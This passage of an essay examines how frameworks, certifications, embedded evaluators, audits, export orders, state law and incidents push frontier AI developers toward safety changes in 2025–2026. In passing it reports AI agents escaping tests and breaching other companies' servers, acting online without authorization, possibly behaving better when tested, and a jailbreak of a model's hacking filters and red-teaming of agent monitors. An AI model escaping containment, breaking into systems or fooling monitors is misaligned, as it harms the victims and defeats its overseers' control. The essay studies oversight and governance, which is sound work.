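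The scores also don't measure whether a company follows its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company might do more than it writes down, perhaps because its lawyers dislike detailed promises. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, so most give no sign that anyone inside the company checks compliance. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell how careful a company is from how detailed its framework is.

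### A certificate and a code of practice

Some business customers ask AI developers for ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in December 2023. To certify a company, an accredited auditor confirms that it assigns responsibilities, assesses the effects of its systems, keeps records and reviews its own performance. The standard sets no limits on what a model can do, so a company could make a reckless decision, document it thoroughly and keep its certificate.

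Amazon's cloud business obtained the certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Microsoft and Google have it for some of their AI products. No company has publicly refused it, because a company that doesn't want it doesn't apply. The audit provides outside evidence that certain procedures exist, which a framework alone does not. But no frontier developer is publicly known to have delayed a model or changed its tests for severe risks to get certified.

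Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories with the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a framework that defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. So did Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

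Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to companies either way. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses, like Meta, has to show it by other means. From August 2026, the Commission could fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. That probably explains why nearly every leading Western developer signed the code, even though it demands more than the Seoul commitments did. The code's effect on practice is harder to see because companies send much of their evidence to the AI Office in confidence.

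### Weaknesses that outside testers found

Outside testers have a clearer record of changing what companies do. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States created a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

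OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that both government institutes and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had tested its o3 model. These testers received early versions and the final candidates for launch.

Developers have fixed many of the faults that such testers found. In 2025 the American institute reported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the two institutes found ways around them. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's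 systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic later fixed.

In each of these cases, a tester outside the company confirmed the fault, and the company then changed something. These count as documented changes in practice, but the companies gave up little by making them. OpenAI, like the institute, didn't want strangers taking over its customers' ChatGPT sessions. None of the testers asked a company to delay a release, so we can't tell from these cases what would have happened if a fix had taken three months.

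Assessors have also changed what companies tell the public. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview important employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and judged whether Anthropic was justified in removing passages from the public version (METR, 2026). That May, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and published a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make in response (METR, 2026).

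### The demand for deeper access

By then many evaluators thought that testing a nearly finished model was not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and a tester who sees only the model can't examine those. Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

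Researchers had been making such arguments since at least January 2024. In January 2026 a large group of them asked for access to training processes, governance records and staff. That spring Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR spend a month examining their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

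Anthropic and OpenAI first promised outside assessors standing access in September 2026, two months after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

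Apollo published its call for access equal to an employee's on September 29, after both pledges but before either company had announced terms, so it was bargaining over details. It also had an interest in the outcome, since OpenAI chose it as an assessor seven weeks later.

### Two arrangements for embedded assessors

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations.

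| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, under separate terms for each assessor |
| Scope | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | A defined subject for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in categories set in advance, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information |
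| Delay | METR's first report came out within three weeks of the announcement | OpenAI can ask assessors to wait before publishing |
| Funding | METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The four assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. Apollo has placed six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report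 mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like ordinary contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access than the agreement provides. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report and hear disputes that OpenAI's executives don't resolve.

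The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the intended benefit of embedding, because Apollo and others had asked for embedding largely to examine models before release. The committee will at least learn what Transluce found, but if it does nothing, the public may never know there was a problem.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics made the same point about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation.

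Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had asked it to define how staff may work with outside assessors. The approved list does that, but it makes it harder for a worried employee to speak up.

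Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's September pledge. That seems right, judging by the published terms. Still, both companies have let outsiders see material they used to keep private, and the assessors have confirmed this, so the arrangements are documented changes in practice. The companies also give up a little control, mostly over what others can say about them.

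### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first report under the new arrangement. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

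The episode shows both what such access can achieve and what its limits are. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

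No outsider could have made that correction from public documents. But a reader who doubts METR's wider conclusions can't check most of the evidence behind them. In its report on four companies that spring, METR had stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Deeper access may make an assessor's conclusions even harder to check, because an assessor who sees more of a company's secrets will base more of its conclusions on things it can't publish.

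According to NPR, the report also raised concern outside Anthropic about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. An assessor with no power over a release may therefore still influence it indirectly, by giving lawmakers or customers a reason to act.

### Full audits and compliance reviews

Some researchers want to go further and have AI developers audited much as public companies are. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its systems from theft, and how its leaders make decisions.

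Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

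They don't expect developers to volunteer for all this. Governments could, for example, require an audit before buying a model for hospitals or the military, and require their suppliers to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks. The pressure on developers would then come from buyers and insurers, and auditors would make the judgments that those groups can't make themselves. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or the insurance start-up AIUC, which could all gain work or influence if governments followed this advice.

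A compliance review is a more limited option, in which a reviewer checks only whether a company did what its framework says. At Larch, the reviewer would compare the date the assessor received each model with the model's release date and look for any gap shorter than 42 days. In a full audit, the reviewer would also judge whether 42 days is long enough.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside verification but worries that people are discussing it too early. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of a model's behavior, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the model to pass them, so an auditor who certified such a model would be offering an opinion. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public, so that researchers can argue about it and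 develop standards that an auditor could later apply.

This objection applies much less to compliance reviews, because a release date is easier to establish than a model's intentions. But a review can only be as demanding as the framework it checks, and most of the frameworks scored 20 percent or less. A company could also make its next review easier by promising less in its framework.

### Whether assessors soften their findings

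An assessor who needs a developer's permission to work has a reason not to offend it. Financial auditors can face similar pressure because their clients pay them. In 2000 the audit firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from advising it, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

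Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can end its access whenever it likes. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for its income, so money is not the main concern. But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

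METR's conduct so far gives some reason to trust it. It told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed and criticized the wording of a claim that mattered to the company, which an assessor trying to please its host would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't see a finding that an assessor decided not to write down, so a few critical reports can't prove that dependence on the company has no effect. The real test would be whether METR reported a finding that gave Anthropic a reason to hold back a profitable model.

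Developers can also influence the result by choosing the assessor. OpenAI picked its four assessors and limited what each would study. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator and will pay it, although Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A consulting firm with many corporate clients has more reason than a nonprofit to avoid a reputation for embarrassing clients.

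Several remedies don't need a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors disclose their financial ties, that everyone use standard terms so companies can't shop around for the most lenient assessor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an assessor. Transluce will report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot under AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for their own work, so readers can at least compare what different developers allowed.

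Governments could do more by guaranteeing that an assessor keeps its access after an unwelcome report. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Guaranteed access would matter more to METR than funding, because METR can raise donations elsewhere but has no other way to get access to Anthropic.

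## The case that only law or a serious incident moves developers

Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and probably only a government could prevent that. Skeptics of voluntary pressure think the same is true of almost every safety measure that costs a developer substantial money. They argue that employees, investors, customers and assessors can win small changes, but that developers make large ones only when the law requires it or something goes badly wrong.

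### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts with the cost of training a frontier model, which is so high that only investors and cloud companies expecting a large return will pay it. If they thought a developer might shelve a finished model for the good of humanity, they would have reason to fund a less scrupulous competitor. So even a company founded to make AI safe has to behave much like any other profit-seeking corporation to stay at the frontier.

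Such a company will still do a lot for safety, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. Skeptics expect it to agree to requests that improve the product or require little sacrifice. Much of the record fits that expectation. For example, OpenAI stopped training on business customers' data, released former staff from their promise not to criticize it, and fixed security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day.

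Sometimes, though, a company gains more by being first than by being careful. Its frontier safety framework doesn't restrain it much then, because the managers who wrote the framework can rewrite it. Outsiders also don't reliably punish a company for having no framework. Meta published none until February 2025 and did not obviously lose business as a result.

Skeptics conclude that developers will accept costly restraint only if a rule also binds their competitors or a shock makes inaction more expensive. Larch, the invented developer, lost a $60 million contract because it held its model for 42 days of testing and its rival released sooner. If a law had required both to wait 42 days, the rival would not have had that advantage. If a hastily released model had just shut down a hospital network, the retailer awarding the contract might itself have insisted on the 42 days of testing.

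### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which was better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters to block hacking. Two days later Amazon told the White House that its researchers had "jailbroken" Fable, meaning they had found a way to word requests that got past the filters. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

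Officials first spent hours on Friday, June 12, urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Dario Amodei had refused either to fix the problem or to pull the model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

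The order took a released model off the market in under five hours, after a day of requests had failed to do so. None of the petitions, shareholder votes or contracts in earlier sections had that effect. It was also a serious loss for Anthropic, which went without its best product for nearly three weeks while preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the company's valuation depended on worldwide use of its most advanced models.

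Amazon could have dropped Fable from its own catalog, but customers could still have gotten the model from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Amazon's warning stopped Fable everywhere only because the government acted on it.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The Commerce Department let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

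It is much less clear that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders ask every day. Officials may also have had another reason for acting, one that a better filter on Fable would not address. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization it tied to the Chinese Communist Party had been using Mythos.

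The Commerce Department has often sent similar letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Other agencies did not formally review it first. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law didn't require such a review. The department could act within a day partly because it didn't have to show its evidence to anyone.

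### A voluntary framework with an order behind it

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, Trump had signed an executive order setting up what it called a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency would run classified tests on the models. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the review. The final version allowed 30, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

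Officials nonetheless treated the release of Fable as the first test of the new arrangement and had told Anthropic so, according to the Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. When OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter, the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default.

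| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to obtain a license | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody outside Anthropic | Partners whose names OpenAI had given the government |
| Time until the government allowed general use | 18 days | 12 days |

OpenAI had been briefing officials on its plans, so it might have agreed to a short delay without any threat. But it had intended to make the model available to everyone, and it had just seen Anthropic receive an order after refusing a similar request. That order was most likely much of the reason OpenAI agreed.

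Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument from the right. A developer that declines a review still breaks no law. The framework falls between a request and a command because the government has said it won't require a license but has shown that it can impose one overnight.

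The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies may see the details. Smaller developers complained, and critics fear that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the text was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders therefore can't compare it with what the companies or the government do, so it isn't a written policy in the sense used here.

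### The attorneys general and OpenAI's structure

State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the company needed both states' attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. Their talks with OpenAI took most of 2025. Besides keeping the nonprofit in control, they obtained several conditions when the restructuring closed that October:

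- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

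OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release. But a company can withdraw a power it gave voluntarily, perhaps just when the committee wants to use it. After October 2025, OpenAI could not withdraw this power without risking a lawsuit from two states.

The change took ten months from OpenAI's first public plan, far longer than the export-control order or the week OpenAI took to drop its non-disparagement terms. OpenAI also conceded much more than it had by dropping those terms. It gave up its plan to free the business from the nonprofit and accepted that a committee could stop a profitable product. No group of employees or investors had won a comparable concession.

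The attorneys general never had to sue OpenAI. Much of SoftBank's money depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of the year, so even a lawsuit the company expected to win would have been dangerous. The investors had set that deadline for their own benefit, but it also strengthened the states' threat.

### What SB 53 added

California's first attempt at a law on frontier models was SB 1047. It would have made developers write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and the attorney general could have sought damages if they failed, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such duty of care and relies mainly on disclosure. Besides following a published framework, a large developer must now:

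- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The last duty applies even to speeches and blog posts, so an executive who exaggerates how well the company controls its models can now expose the company to a fine.

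SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior who can deal with it. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. The *Right to Warn* letter asked for an anonymous channel in June 2024, with little visible result outside OpenAI. The law's requirements took effect for every large developer on January 1, 2026.

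But the law gives employees less than the letter asked for. Its special protections don't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with severe risks, or anyone who goes to the press as a last resort. The law also doesn't list outside assessors such as METR as recipients, so it would offer little help in a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's communication with METR.

SB 53 came into force almost two years after a state senator introduced SB 1047, a more demanding bill that failed. SB 53 placed little burden on the companies. Leading developers already published frameworks and model cards, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. If companies resist burdensome requests, they are likely to resist burdensome laws too.

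Research on lobbying supports that. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said the industry was influencing which issues policymakers considered. Most worried that this would lead to weak rules or none, and gave examples such as attempts to raise the thresholds for coverage under the EU's AI Act. But most also thought that companies had not yet made US policy serve their interests at the public's expense.

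### The breach of Hugging Face

Skeptics who doubt that legislators will act in time put more weight on incidents. The best recent example is the July 2026 disclosure that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Nolan reported that by early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during testing.

OpenAI asked METR to examine the breach, and in September it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The two months after the disclosure brought more progress toward deeper access than over two years of argument had. OpenAI's main concession was giving up some control over what outsiders could learn.

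This incident was less severe than the catastrophes skeptics usually have in mind. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the victim was another technology company. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If an incident this limited can lead a company to let in outside evaluators, a disaster might change much more, though only after people had been harmed.

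Incidents can also lead to laws. Conner cites the recent hacking disclosures as a reason for Congress to act, and members have introduced two bills on the subject, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Even a demonstration of what a model can do may be enough to prompt government action. Trump's June order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic made that announcement two months before the public could use a version of the model.

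### Replies to the skeptics

Anthropic's conduct is hard to fit into the first premise. When it announced Mythos in April, it gave the model only to selected organizations, though no law stopped it from selling the model widely. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Many business customers had negotiated immediate deletion, so this was a real concession, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the policy carries "real costs". Skeptics can answer that a company this successful can afford some caution, and that a major cyberattack using its model would have cost it more. But if profit-seeking can explain this much caution, the premise no longer shows that developers will accept only requests that cost them little.

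Officials also borrowed from voluntary practice. The frameworks in SB 53 started as METR's idea, and OpenAI had announced its committee's power to delay a release a year before the attorneys general secured a similar one. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the federal framework would probably mirror evaluations the government was already carrying out with developers' consent. Without those earlier voluntary measures, officials would have known less about what to require and how long it would take.

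Skeptics worry that lawmakers who start from a text that companies wrote may never consider measures the companies left out. SB 53 lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable, just as the voluntary frameworks did. A legislature that started from nuclear or aviation rules might have set the level itself.

The threat of law can make a request effective before anyone passes or enforces a law. Without a lawsuit, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control. It also limited GPT-5.6 without an order, and most leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice knowing that binding rules backed it. So a petition or an assessor's report can matter even if the company ignores it, provided a regulator reads it. But the threat has to be credible. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.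 Developers would have less reason to make concessions to California if Congress were about to override the state's rules.

The skeptics' argument also assumes that governments will use their power to demand more safety. The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just months later, it restricted the company's models on the grounds that malicious users might get past their safeguards. In principle, officials who can hold back a model in secret could also favor a competitor or demand that a developer remove a safeguard. Conner worries that they might secretly make a release depend on what a model says about politics.

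Anthropic and Conner both accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and both want a statute to govern how it does so. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. In June, Anthropic had to shut down Fable because of a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Under a statute like the one Conner proposes, it could have asked a judge to look at the evidence.

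## Did the outside demand cause the change?

People who disagree about whether voluntary pressure works often cite the same event. On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand AI employees signed a letter calling for tools to pace AI development, and three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. Someone who believes staff have influence can credit the letter, while a skeptic can argue that OpenAI paused because its agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

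### Why timing proves little

Companies sometimes respond to a demand by announcing something they had already planned. A large developer publishes new safety measures so often that one will probably appear within weeks of any open letter, whether or not the letter influenced it. The company may be happy to let the letter's signers take credit. A company may also make a real concession but hide it, to avoid encouraging other groups to make demands.

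Outside pressures also tend to come at the same time, because everyone reacts to the same news. In the weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had breached other companies' systems, the White House finished its framework for reviewing new models, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the internet without authorization during a routine test. This makes it hard to attribute the announcement to any single cause. Google's two decisions on military contracts, eight years apart, are hard to compare for the same reason.

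Failed demands leave less evidence than successful ones. Suppose outsiders make 100 demands and companies grant 10. If journalists report 8 of the 10 successes but only 18 of the 90 refusals, readers will see a success rate of 31 percent (8 of 26), about three times the true rate.

Some successes also stay hidden. Apple's private pressure on xAI became public only because three senators had written to Apple. A developer that drops a plan because it expects staff to object may leave no record. The public record probably overstates how often open campaigns succeed, but nobody knows how many private requests are missing from it.

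### Three tests

The most direct evidence comes from documents and people involved in the decision, such as a contract, an email, meeting minutes or testimony under oath. The best example so far is SoftBank's contract with OpenAI, which tied SoftBank's funding to OpenAI's restructuring. The reasons executives give in public are weaker evidence because executives choose them with an audience in mind. Participants can also exaggerate the importance of the part they saw.

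It also helps to compare the company with a similar developer that did not face the demand. If both changed in the same way at the same time, the demand may have made no difference. But there are few frontier developers, and they copy each other. Anthropic dropped its non-disparagement terms soon after former OpenAI employees exposed OpenAI's. Someone who only compared the two companies would see the same change at both and wrongly conclude that the exposure had achieved nothing.

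A third test is how closely the change matches the request. If the hospitals ask Larch for 42 days of testing and Larch adopts exactly 42 days, coincidence is unlikely. But if Larch hires two safety researchers after the hospitals ask for "more caution", the hiring would be weak evidence that the hospitals caused it. Even a close match can mislead if the outsiders had heard what the company was planning, or if so many groups made different requests that one was bound to fit.

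### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a company post dated August 18, confirms that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

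If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it began by about August 4, a week after the staff letter. But OpenAI had already been restricting models for similar reasons. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published eight days before the letter, describes how OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring.

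The August post gives two reasons for the new measures: the Hugging Face breach, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's definition of that level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

The second reason is unusually credible because OpenAI had written the relevant rule the year before. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs strong safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on August 7 it would slow work on Astra until it had the required safeguards. OpenAI's leaders still had a choice, because the framework lets them reject the advice of the company's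 internal safety group. The rule also doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI was securing research systems whose weaknesses the Hugging Face breach had exposed, and Astra played no part in that breach.

The staff letter does much worse on these tests, because it was addressed to the US government and did not ask any company to pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter and also spoke to reporters about the pause. He said he expected models to improve much faster than before, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Worry about that pace could have led him both to sign the letter and to support the pause.

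The letter did influence the company's language. OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of its August post. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed "pacing the frontier" among the company's policy aims and promised concrete proposals soon. These are only statements, but they match the letter's request more closely than the pause does.

Other developers provide a rough comparison. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic in early September as the second of the leading developers to disclose a pause. Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Google and Meta employees had signed the same letter, and Meta had also had a breach, but neither company had disclosed a pause by then. So neither the employees' signatures nor a breach always led to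 a disclosed pause.

OpenAI paused training again in September and linked the pause to another model's escape from a restricted environment on September 20, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Pauses have followed the companies' own failures several times within a few months, which makes those incidents a more likely cause than the letter.

Some people doubt that OpenAI paused training for safety. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that some internet users called the pause marketing, or an excuse for training runs that were going badly. OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its growth, and its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. A company losing that much might welcome a reason to postpone an expensive run.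 But OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and a company that only wanted to save money would have little reason to add that expense. Outsiders can't check the losses or the monitoring estimate, and the evidence for the pause comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company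 moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects. Anthropic also postponed some product launches, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026).

If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic gave up time and probably some revenue. Outsiders cannot see when a training run starts, so for now they have only the company's word. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the dates.

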